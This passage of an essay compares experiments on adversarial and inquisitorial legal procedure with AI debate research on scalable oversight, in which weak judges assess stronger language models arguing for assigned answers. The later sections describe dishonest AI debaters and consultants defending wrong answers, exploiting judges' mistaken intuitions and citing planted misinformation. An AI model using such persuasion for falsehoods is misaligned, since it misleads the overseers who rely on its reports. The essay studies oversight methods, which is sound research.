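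In a third experiment, only 29 students made plea bargaining offers. Those on the prosecution side named the lowest fine they would accept, and those on the defence side named the highest they would pay, on a scale from 0 to 100 days' income. If the defence's maximum was at least as high as the prosecution's minimum, the fine would be the midpoint. The average was 70 days for the prosecution and 18 for the defence, so most pairs would have failed to agree. Engel and Glöckner argue that exaggerating was against both sides' interests because it made a deal less likely, but exaggerating could also get a side better terms if there was a deal. If the defence will pay up to 60 days, a prosecutor who names a minimum of 50 instead of 40 raises the fine from 50 to 55. Bargaining tactics may therefore explain some of the gap, although the students also disagreed about whether Hans was guilty.

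Other studies have found similar effects. Engel and Glöckner describe an experiment by Dan Simon, Doug Stenstrom and Stephen Read in which people investigated an alleged case of cheating for either the university or the student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their verdicts still differed by 17 percentage points depending on whom they worked for, and they wanted their own side to win. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 American law students to one side of an injury case, note that earlier research found lawyers and law students overconfident, on average, about cases they represented.

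Spamann (2024) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people negotiating for themselves wrote down the weaknesses of their own case beforehand. This eliminated both the bias and the failures to agree that it had caused. Spamann also mentions a warning that parties and advocates may go through different psychological processes, so it isn't clear that lawyers would benefit in the same way.

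In *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), Dan Simon, a law professor at the University of Southern California, draws this research together. He argues that playing an adversarial role moves people's whole view of a case towards that role, including how they interpret evidence, what they believe, what they want and how they feel. He thinks this does real harm to the legal process. Simon has done much of the research himself, and had already proposed a similar theory for competition in general. Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Adversarial Mindset*, argued that contestants tend to adopt a self-serving view of the dispute. The evidence supports him on the direction of the effect. It's less clear about the size, which ranged from large among Murrie's experts to barely detectable among Otzipka and Volbert's participants. (Researchers who assign an AI system to argue against its own view can ask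 a similar question about the system.)

### A smaller leaning and more skewed evidence

These experiments don't contradict the 1972 result, but they make it less useful as an argument for adversarial trials. Having two presenters may weaken a judge's leaning towards guilt, but in a real trial it also changes the evidence. The arrangement helps overall only if the reduction in bias outweighs the harm to the evidence.

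Suppose the parties have found twenty equally strong facts, fifteen of them favouring one side. A neutral presenter passes on all twenty. With two partisans, the weaker side searches harder, and the judge hears thirteen facts against seven, roughly the proportion in the 1973 experiment. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the judge has an unjustified leaning towards guilt equivalent to four facts, and that hearing two partisans reduces it to two. The table gives the judge's position, measured in facts.

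| Side with the weaker evidence | What the evidence supports | Judge's view with one neutral presenter | Judge's view with two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 10 towards guilt | 14 towards guilt | 8 towards guilt |
| Prosecution | 10 towards innocence | 6 towards innocence | 4 towards innocence |

When the defence has the weaker evidence, the skew works against the judge's leaning towards guilt, and two partisans bring the judge closer to what the evidence supports. When the prosecution has the weaker evidence, the skew and the leaning both push towards guilt, and the judge ends up further from what the evidence supports than with a neutral presenter, even though the leaning has halved. Two partisans would help this defendant only if they removed more of the leaning than they added in skew.

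The 1972 experiment could not have revealed this problem, because it used twenty-five facts for each side. When the evidence was balanced, the partisans in the 1973 study did not skew it either. So in 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind had tested adversarial presentation where its effect on the evidence was likely to do the least harm.

A judge who understood these effects could try to allow for them, which may be easier with lawyers than with witnesses and experts. If listeners in 1972 were discounting what the prosecutor read out, they could do so because they knew which side the prosecutor was on. A witness who talks to one side's lawyer and then describes a fight slightly too favourably for that side still sounds like an eyewitness, and a risk score looks much the same whoever paid for it. When each side calls its own expert, the judge can see that the scores differ but still has to guess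 how much of the difference depends on who hired each expert.

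## Experiments and models that score accuracy

The tavern case had no right verdict, so it could not show whether a judge in this position still decides correctly. Around 2000, economists and political scientists began running laboratory disputes that had a correct answer. Economic theorists had already worked out conditions under which two self-interested parties should lead a decision-maker to the truth, and some of the experiments tested their predictions.

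### A damaging fact and who knows about it

In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published an experiment in which participants had to uncover the evidence as well as present it. Two parties disputed a sum of money before a referee. "Mr. Right" deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong" had information that would discredit him but that the referee didn't know.

In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive until the decision, and the parties controlled the search for facts and their presentation. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and then decided, while the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The inquisitorial version therefore had the active judge that Damaska had found missing from the 1972 experiment.

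The researchers also varied what the parties knew at the start. The inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial version did better when Mr. Right had a clue to it.

A dispute over a used car suggests why. The seller knows that the car was once flooded, and the buyer knows only that it keeps breaking down. Under adversarial procedure, the buyer doesn't know what to ask, the seller keeps quiet, and the referee can't step in. Under inquisitorial procedure, the referee can ask the seller for the car's whole history. (The buyer could ask that too, so this can't be the full explanation, but people may find it harder to be evasive with the person who will decide their case.) Now suppose the buyer has found a repair bill from a town that flooded that spring. Under adversarial procedure, the buyer now knows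 what to ask and has a strong motive to ask it. Under inquisitorial procedure, the buyer is just a witness, and the bill helps only if the referee sees why it matters.

Brett and Freedman disagreed about whether a judge's freedom to investigate helps the search for truth. Judging by these results, the answer depends partly on what the parties know before the hearing. Rules that make them exchange documents in advance, like those in American civil courts, should therefore favour adversarial procedure. The experiment doesn't show how often real litigants start with a clue. Its Mr. Wrong also knew he was hiding something, whereas many losing parties sincerely believe they are right.

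In experiments published in 2014, Sevier found that people tended to see inquisitorial procedure as better at finding the truth and adversarial procedure as fairer. Their impression about truth-finding matches the results of only one half of Block and Parker's experiment.

### What silence should tell the referee

Sometimes the referee must decide without learning the damaging fact, but a shrewd referee may still infer something from who kept quiet.

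Barton Lipman, an economist at Boston University, sets out the basic argument in his *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), using an entrepreneur who wants as much money as possible from an investor. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3 million, and the entrepreneur can prove its value. If the entrepreneur stayed silent whatever the value, the investor would assume the average, 2 million. An entrepreneur with a 3 million project would therefore do better by proving it. The investor would then assume an average of 1.5 million from anyone who stayed silent, so an entrepreneur with a 2 million project would prove its value too. Only an entrepreneur with the worst project would stay silent, and the investor would learn the project's value in every case. Economists call this *unravelling*. It requires that the entrepreneur can prove any true fact.

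In court, a party that is in the right may stay silent because it has no evidence to show. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1996; final version 1998) compares the two procedures in a model where the parties report only what suits them. Although the model assumes that an arbitrator who investigates personally is as well informed as the two parties are on average, the adversarial procedure is strictly better.

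A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The claimant deserves to win 50 of 100 disputes, and the defendant deserves to win the other 50. A claimant who is in the right can prove it 80 per cent of the time, and a defendant who is in the right can do so 40 per cent of the time. Neither side can prove anything false, and neither will produce evidence that helps the other.

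| | Claimant in the right | Defendant in the right |
|---|---|---|
| The party in the right proves it | 40 cases | 20 cases |
| Nobody proves anything | 10 cases | 30 cases |

When neither side proves anything, the arbitrator should decide for the defendant, because a claimant with a good case would usually have been able to prove it. This rule gives the wrong decision in only ten cases out of 100. An arbitrator who investigates personally and finds the truth 60 per cent of the time has to guess in the other forty cases and gets about twenty wrong.

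If $q_C$ and $q_D$ are the two parties' chances of having proof when they are in the right, the number of errors in a hundred cases is

$$50\,(1 - \max\{q_C, q_D\}) \quad \text{with two parties, and} \quad 50\left(1 - \frac{q_C + q_D}{2}\right) \quad \text{with one investigator.}$$

Accuracy under adversarial procedure thus depends on the better-informed party. If the defendant has a 40 per cent chance of being informed, raising the claimant's chance from zero to 40 per cent doesn't improve accuracy, but any further increase reduces errors. Shin attributed the superiority of adversarial procedure to these increasing returns, which an arbitrator's own information doesn't have.

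The adversarial procedure's whole advantage in the example comes from the forty silent cases. An arbitrator who tossed a coin in those cases would make twenty mistakes, the same as the investigator. An arbitrator with a prior leaning can do worse. Suppose the arbitrator wrongly believes that 80 per cent of claimants deserve to win. Silence counts against the claimant by three to one, but the leaning favours the claimant by four to one, so the arbitrator decides all forty silent cases for the claimant and gets thirty wrong. The same arbitrator would get only twenty wrong by investigating personally. In this example, a leaning towards the better-informed party makes the adversarial procedure less accurate than investigation, while a leaning towards the other party does not reduce its accuracy.

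Real referees don't seem to make the inference that Shin's model depends on. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2004, examined the cases in their experiment where the decisive fact had stayed hidden. Their decision-makers did not reason from silence as Shin had proposed, and the inquisitorial ones were more accurate than the adversarial ones. One possible reason is that a referee who has questioned a witness has at least seen the witness dodge the question.

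The adversarial referees were also more likely to divide the money equally. In the example above, splitting the stake in all forty silent cases would send as much money to the wrong people as twenty wrong verdicts, which cancels the adversarial advantage. An equal split is reasonable for someone who can't tell who is right and dislikes large mistakes. But a referee who is 70 per cent sure and splits $100 will always give the wrong person $50, whereas awarding everything to the likelier winner would give the wrong person $30 on average.

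### Paying people to look

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole had predicted that advocates would lead to compromises and a single investigator to more extreme decisions. Their 1999 article on advocates was mainly about how to get anyone to look for evidence.

Suppose a council may close a street to cars, leave it open, or compromise by closing it at weekends. If it received evidence for only one side, it would choose that side. Evidence for both sides, or for neither, would lead to the compromise. Searching for either kind of evidence takes $10 worth of effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The council can't observe the effort and can tie pay only to its final decision.

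A single investigator who searches on both sides and succeeds on both produces the compromise, which is also what an investigator who did nothing would produce. So the council can't reward a compromise without rewarding idleness. If it pays a bonus only when the evidence leads to closing the street or leaving it open, searching on one side earns the bonus 40 per cent of the time. Searching on both earns it

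$$2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 48 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points, because it may undo the first. To make it worth $10, the bonus has to be $125, and the council pays $60 on average.

The council could instead hire one advocate for each side and pay each only if that side wins. An advocate can win only by searching, and one who searches wins 24 per cent of the time, when that search succeeds and the opponent's fails. A bonus of about $42 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The council pays the two advocates a total of $20 on average, which just covers the cost of their searches, and gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

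This holds only if pay depends on the decision alone. If the council could pay $25 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would also do both searches for $20. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the approach to pay that depends on the information provided, and concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

Both models are about how much a decision-maker learns. Neither explains how an advocate could counteract a leaning that the decision-maker already has.

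### How rival parties can offset a jury's leaning

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that starts out favouring one side and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each side has selected what helps it. They found that the jury would still reach the same decision as it would with full information, as long as both sides chose to produce evidence.

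This happens because of when each side stops searching. In a simple version of the argument, a proportion $\theta$ of the undiscovered facts favour the plaintiff and the rest favour the defendant. Each search costs $c$ and turns up one fact, so a helpful fact costs the plaintiff $c/\theta$ on average and the defendant $c/(1-\theta)$. The jury counts the facts on each side and treats its own leaning as a few extra facts it has already heard. If $P$ and $D$ are the plaintiff's and defendant's totals, including those extra facts, the jury awards the plaintiff a share $P/(P+D)$ of the stake $S$.

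Each side keeps searching until one more helpful fact would cost as much as it gains. For the plaintiff and the defendant respectively, this means

$$\frac{S\,D}{(P+D)^2} = \frac{c}{\theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S\,P}{(P+D)^2} = \frac{c}{1-\theta}.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{P}{P+D} = \theta.$$

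The jury's award matches the true proportion, and the size of its leaning has dropped out of the result.

Take a stake of $12,500 and a cost of $100 per search, with 60 per cent of the facts favouring the plaintiff. An unbiased jury hears eighteen facts for the plaintiff and twelve for the defendant, and awards 60 per cent. Now suppose the jury starts with a leaning towards the defendant worth six facts. The defendant gets the benefit of those six for nothing and so stops after finding six more. The plaintiff still finds eighteen, and the jury's tally is again eighteen to twelve. The table compares this with a neutral official who gives the same jury a representative sample of thirty facts. (Fractions of a fact are harmless in a model.)

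| Leaning towards the defendant, in facts | Facts from the plaintiff | Facts from the defendant | Award after hearing both parties | Award after hearing a neutral official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 15 | 18.5 | 0 | 55% | 40% |
| 30 | 17.4 | 0 | 37% | 30% |

In the last two rows, the defendant has nothing to gain by searching, so the condition that both sides produce evidence fails. The leaning then affects the award, though less than it would with the neutral official.

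This reaches the 1972 conclusion in a different way. The presenters in 1972 had a fixed set of facts, so neither could do more or less work in response to the listeners' leaning. If Froeb and Kobayashi are right, the experiment left out one way that adversarial procedure might correct a bias.

However, the calculation also assumes that searching costs both sides the same and that both know which way the jury leans. If the defendant can search at half the cost, the award falls from 60 per cent to 43 per cent, even with an unbiased jury. The fact-buying experiment gives another reason to doubt the calculation. In the model, when the jury is unbiased, each side makes thirty searches, and because their efforts are equal the jury hears a fair mixture. In the experiment, the law students with weak cases searched harder.

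The theorists themselves later reached a more cautious conclusion. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party with a neutral one that averages a sample, and found that neither was always superior. Suppose six witnesses put a car's speed at 41, 43, 45, 46, 48 and 65 miles an hour, and the true speed was 45. A neutral investigator averages them and gets 48. If each party calls only its best witness, the court hears 41 and 65 and might settle on the midpoint, 53. The one wild estimate distorts the midpoint much more than the average. But if witnesses are never more than five miles an hour out, and every error within that range is equally likely, the midpoint of the extremes tends to be closer to the truth than the average. The parties may also have better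 information than the investigator.

In all these examples the parties could hide facts but couldn't invent them. Vaccari (2023, *Journal of Economic Theory*) points out that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed opponents when the consequences of misreporting are serious enough to deter them from it. When they aren't deterred, the decision-maker may hear conflicting advice and choose badly.

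### Competing experts who were free to lie

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested the case where lying carries no penalty. The 324 participants, recruited at a large American university, answered maths problems from the SAT, the college admissions test. They had sixty seconds for each problem, which had two possible answers. A correct answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one lost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing.

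A control group worked alone. In the other conditions, the experimenter picked two participants before each problem to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for every participant who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every one who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentives. Usually eleven people answered, so each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Each expert recommended an answer and could lie. The people answering knew that one expert benefited when they were right and the other when they were wrong, but not which was which.

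Hearing the two experts' recommendations raised participants' chance of a correct answer by about 14 percentage points, with a margin of error that just included zero. In theory, participants should have ignored both experts, because they couldn't tell the friendly one from the hostile one. Nearly all of the benefit came from problems where both experts told the truth, which raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 points. Participants seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were right. This was a good rule, because the experts could agree on a falsehood only if the friendly one lied too, and both lied only twice.

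Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition induces people to tell the truth. But every expert in the experiment had a competitor, so we can't tell whether competition made the hostile experts honest or whether some people are honest anyway. Boudreau and McCubbins also argue that their results give no reason to switch to an inquisitorial system, although they didn't test one and compared their subjects only with people who had no help.

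Other conditions gave the experts a reason to be truthful or let them argue. In some, an expert who lied paid a fine of $1, $5 or $15. In others, the experimenter checked the recommendations and replaced false ones. In the conditions that let them argue, the experts took turns explaining their answers, up to three turns each, and the participants read a transcript. Some experts could do this for free and others paid $1 a turn.

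The reason-giving conditions are the most interesting because the hostile expert always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so participants could never rely on the two agreeing. Participants who read the exchange with no fine were still 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. The gain over working alone was 51 points with a $1 fine and 56 with a $15 fine, so most of the effect of fines came from having one at all, not from making it larger.

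Psychologists who work with mock jurors have found less benefit in opposing experts. In *Expert Evidence*, a research summary, Margaret Kovera describes experiments in which an expert relied on a flawed study. Cross-examination did not make jurors better at noticing the flaws. Calling an opposing expert seemed to make them more sceptical of expert evidence generally, without making them more sensitive to the quality of the methods. In one of these experiments (Levett and Kovera, 2008), jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony convicted more often, whether or not that expert had discussed the first expert's methods.

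The difference may come from what the listeners could check. Someone who has forgotten how to solve an equation can often recognise the right step when an expert points to it, but noticing that a study lacks a control group doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a control group is for. Kovera reports that jurors who enjoy thinking hard seem to understand that flaw better.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) examined this directly using data from the maths experiment. It compared participants above and below the median SAT maths score, and easy problems with hard ones, defining a hard problem as one that fewer than half of the control group had solved. The table shows estimated earnings per problem, in cents.

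| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts, no reasons | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Two experts, free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Two experts, $1 turns | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| Two experts, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |

In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, exchanging reasons seems to have helped the weaker and stronger participants by about the same amount. The gap between them was 7 cents both when people worked alone and when the experts exchanged reasons for free. When the experts paid for their turns, the gap was 11 cents, compared with 12 cents with no reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins say that exchanging reasons closed the gap, because the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error changed more than the gap did.

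On easy problems, a free exchange of reasons raised earnings from 29 cents to 45, which would mean that 95 per cent of answers were correct if nobody left a blank. On hard problems, people earned 12 cents, equivalent to about 62 per cent correct and no better than the 13 cents they earned after hearing two bare recommendations. With the $1 fine, people earned 36 cents on hard problems. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most participants couldn't follow the reasons, or that the experts gave up explaining and accused each other of lying instead.

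## How AI debate experiments line up with the courtroom experiments

Like Boudreau and McCubbins's participants, the judge of an AI debate chooses between two answers after hearing from better-informed speakers who are free to lie. Since 2023, AI researchers have run similar experiments with language models as speakers, judges or both, and several have found that judges do better with two opposed speakers than with one. This resembles the 1972 finding, except that the lone speaker in these experiments argues for one answer, while the lone presenter in 1972 read out the facts for both sides.

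### The conditions in AI debate research

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later studies followed. Its questions were about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one of the answers to a judge who couldn't, using short quotes that the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. After the opening statements, the judge and the debaters took turns. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer at every turn, and decided when to end the debate.

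For comparison, Michael and colleagues devised *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer was right half the time. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a system's answers and may reward convincing falsehoods.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had language models do all the arguing. They also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including hidden-story questions, mathematics and logic, and used language models as judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves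 Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads one-sided arguments for both answers but neither speaker sees what the other has written.

The table gives the share of correct answers on hidden-story questions in three of the four studies. The judges and speakers differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Study | Judge unaided | Consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
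|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging people | not tested | 74% | not tested | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, people judging models | 60% | 78% | not tested | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models judging models | 48% | 54% | not tested | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, a model judging models | not tested | 68% | 75% | 77% |

When Michael and colleagues replaced their human speakers with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges answered correctly 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. All four studies used models far weaker than current ones, so their designs are now more informative than their scores.

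### Why consultancy is easy to beat

A judge who trusts a consultant will do badly however good the arguments are, because half the consultants are defending a wrong answer. Let $t$ be the share of honest consultants the judge believes and $d$ the share of dishonest ones. The judge's accuracy is then

$$\frac{t + (1 - d)}{2},$$

and the judge agrees with the consultant a share $a = (t + d)/2$ of the time. Substituting for $d$ gives an accuracy of $t + \tfrac{1}{2} - a$, which can't exceed $1.5 - a$ because $t$ is at most 1. So a judge who agrees with consultants 90 per cent of the time can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more often than that.

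Trust did no comparable damage in 1972. A student who trusted the single presenter completely still heard twenty-five facts for each side.

Kenton and colleagues therefore called consultancy a weak baseline and also tried *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right for 84 per cent of the questions without a hidden text. They compared this with *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. Judges rejected many more of the wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, but also more of the right ones.

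When the adviser is right 84 per cent of the time, the second effect can easily cancel the first. Right answers are then about five times as common as wrong ones, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on the right answers outweighs gaining five points on the wrong ones. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. The same trade-off arises when a decision-maker's prior leaning is accurate, because a procedure that weakens the leaning can also lead to more mistakes.

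### Hearing the other side, rebuttal and hidden text

Debate differs from consultancy in at least two ways: the judge hears the other side, and the speakers can answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these with an intermediate condition as well as double consultancy. They had the judge assess the consultant for each answer separately and then averaged the two judgments. Suppose the judge is 80 per cent sure of answer A after reading the case for A, and 60 per cent sure of B after reading the case for B. The judge has believed both consultants, so one of the two judgments is wrong. But the average probability for A is

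$$\frac{80 + 40}{2} = 60 \text{ per cent},$$

so the more convincing case wins.

Averaging raised accuracy from 68 per cent under consultancy to 72 per cent. Showing the judge both cases together raised it to 75 per cent, and full debate raised it to 77 per cent. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. The other two may not have come from rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. Single-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, produced judgments as accurate as those from two-round debates.

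Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a more recent test with stronger models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. Removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference. However, the critic had already seen the proposed answer when it first responded, so its first response was already partly a rebuttal.

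Rebuttal may matter more when the speakers are good at it. Michael and colleagues' judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale, and humans averaged 2.5 while GPT-4 averaged only 1.6. But Michael and colleagues didn't test double consultancy, so we can't tell how much of their ten-point gap came from rebuttal. A small rebuttal effect would make the debate experiments easier to compare with the 1972 experiment, because the students who read out the tavern facts never answered each other.

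Hiding the text from judges greatly affects their accuracy. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48 per cent unaided and 76 per cent after a debate, but 92.5 per cent when they could read the story. Much of the benefit of debate must therefore have come from the quotes, which gave judges information they could not get otherwise. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did best when they read the text.

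On questions with no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found that debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Compared with answering alone, debate made one of the two mid-strength judges more accurate, while the result for the other was not statistically significant. It made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate, although the strongest was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments could give it little new information.

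The students in the 1972 experiment received all fifty facts however the experimenters presented them, so no speaker could help by revealing something new. AI debate tasks without a hidden text therefore match that experiment better. The hidden-story experiments are more like the 1973 fact-buying study, in which partisans chose what the judge would hear.

### The missing neutral presenter

The table sets the AI conditions beside the two from 1972.

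| Condition | Sides the judge hears | Speakers | Do the speakers answer each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single presenter, 1972 | Both | One neutral reader | No |
| Adversarial presentation, 1972 | Both | Two partisans | No |
| Consultancy | One | One partisan | No |
| Double consultancy | Both | Two partisans | No |
| Debate | Both | Two partisans | Yes |

Consultancy most resembles the halfway point of the tavern case, when students had heard a prosecutor but not yet a defender. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky found that people in that position lean towards what they have heard, even when they know something is missing. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one. Thibaut, Walker and Lind took that for granted and asked whether it matters who presents the two sides.

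Double consultancy comes closer to the single-presenter condition because the judge hears both sides. But its speakers are advocates, so on paper it exactly matches the other 1972 condition, which used opposing advocates. None of the four studies compares double consultancy with one neutral model that presents the case for both answers, which researchers would need to do to repeat the 1972 comparison.

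The nearest recent equivalent is probably an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reported in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, and told them they could get help from a language model that was right most of the time. Everyone then chatted with the model, but half of them first read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. As in 1972, these readers got both sides from a single source, but each argument argued for its answer rather than giving a neutral account.

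Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 74 per cent confident in the model's answer, compared with 83 per cent for someone who hadn't read the arguments. The readers were also more often right when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The result resembles the earlier finding that people judge research more fairly when asked to consider the opposite result. The experiment can't show what a second presenter adds, because no participant heard from two presenters.

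More recent experiments on judges with prior beliefs still compare debate with consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two models debated whether a claim was true, citing reference sources. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for an assigned verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one, with no text hidden from the judges. Both studies recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand, which the four earlier studies mostly did not need to do.

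Researchers have a practical reason to leave out the neutral presenter. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI system could serve as a neutral, inquisitorial magistrate only if its developers had already found a way to make it seek the truth. Debate is supposed to help solve that problem, so a method that needs the problem solved first isn't much of an alternative.

However, a laboratory comparison doesn't need a trustworthy model. Researchers could write arguments for both answers and show every judge the same text. They could tell half the judges that two opposing debaters wrote it, and the other half that a neutral assistant compiled it. If the judges also had known leanings, some correct and some mistaken, this would test the 1972 claim fairly directly. Having a model write the neutral summary would be more realistic, but the results would be harder to interpret because the wording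 might favor the answer the model would give.

### Judges with nothing to correct

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges had never read the stories and had no reason to prefer either answer. Before 91 per cent of the debates, they put the probability of each answer between 45 and 55 per cent. They were like the unprimed students of 1972, for whom the form of presentation made no significant difference. Judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but this can't have been because debate weakened a prior leaning. Michael and colleagues say they did not test debate on judges with strong existing views.

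The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could still make up their minds too early once the debate had begun, which was Fuller's original worry. The researchers reviewed the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong answer. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could challenge the other's claims. In another 8 per cent, the judge switched answers and stopped at once. These judges lost a small number of points for each extra round, which may have hurried them, whereas the students in 1972 had to listen to the end.

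### Other differences, and which way they push

The tavern students received their facts as settled, but a debater can make false claims, so a judge with a mistaken leaning can refuse to believe true ones. The leaning can therefore do more harm, but an opponent who can expose false claims can also help more. How much the opponent helps probably depends on what the judge can verify. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

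AI debates also have right answers, so researchers can measure accuracy. But the evidence then usually favours one side, which should make any effect of presentation on a judge's leaning harder to see than in the tavern case, where the evidence was evenly balanced. A right answer can also make debate look better at correcting bias than it is. Kenton and colleagues found that debaters of every strength were more persuasive when defending the right answer. If a judge drops a mistaken belief after a debate, the reason may be the strength of the evidence, and a neutral presenter might have achieved the same result with it.

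The experiments also differ in what the judge knows about the speakers. In 1972, only the students who heard two presenters had partisans to distrust, so discounting could explain the result. A judge in consultancy knows that the lone speaker may be defending a wrong answer, and so also has reason to discount what it says. If discounting weakens a judge's leaning, it will do so in both debate and consultancy, and comparing the two will understate its effect.

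Judges in many of these experiments can question the speakers, which the students could not. This gives them some of the active role that Damaska found missing. Questions matter most in consultancy, where they are the judge's only way to get at the other side's evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the consultancies that misled their judges, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who already favours the consultant's answer will presumably press less hard, so questioning could make debate's advantage over consultancy larger for biased judges than for neutral ones. Khan and colleagues found that human judges in debate were equally accurate with and without questions.

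Researchers can also remove the judge's questions from consultancy to test what they contribute. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a condition called "Propaganda", in which the judge hears one side and can't ask anything. Arnesen and colleagues also left out the questions, so their consultancy is closer to a one-sided speech than the original was.

The last difference is that researchers often select or train AI debaters to persuade, whereas the students in 1972 only announced facts. Khan and colleagues had each model write up to sixteen versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on the judge's decisions, which raised accuracy by four points, while the same kind of training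 for consultants did not improve it. More persuasive speakers therefore tend to widen the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy.

It might do the reverse with biased judges, because the argument that most persuades a particular judge may be one that fits what the judge already thinks. There is a hint of this in Michael and colleagues' list of mistakes. In 29 per cent of the debates that ended in a mistake, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition of the judge's, even though these judges started with almost no opinion.

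The models' training may hide the problem. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both acknowledge that training chatbots to be honest could handicap the model arguing for the wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe, so assigning them positions may add to the handicap. That tendency would favour the right side when the models know the right answer, but the wrong side when they share the judge's mistaken belief.

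## People with prior beliefs as judges of AI debates

Two teams have since compared AI debate with consultancy, using judges who already had beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with opposite views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and sorted people by whether they knew what scientists had achieved.

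### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

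OpenAI's GPT-4o argued in three rounds, and the judges could ask it questions. Before and after each session, a judge marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o could cite web pages, including misinformation that the researchers had collected to support the wrong answers. The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o what the judge believed, so it couldn't tailor its arguments to those beliefs.

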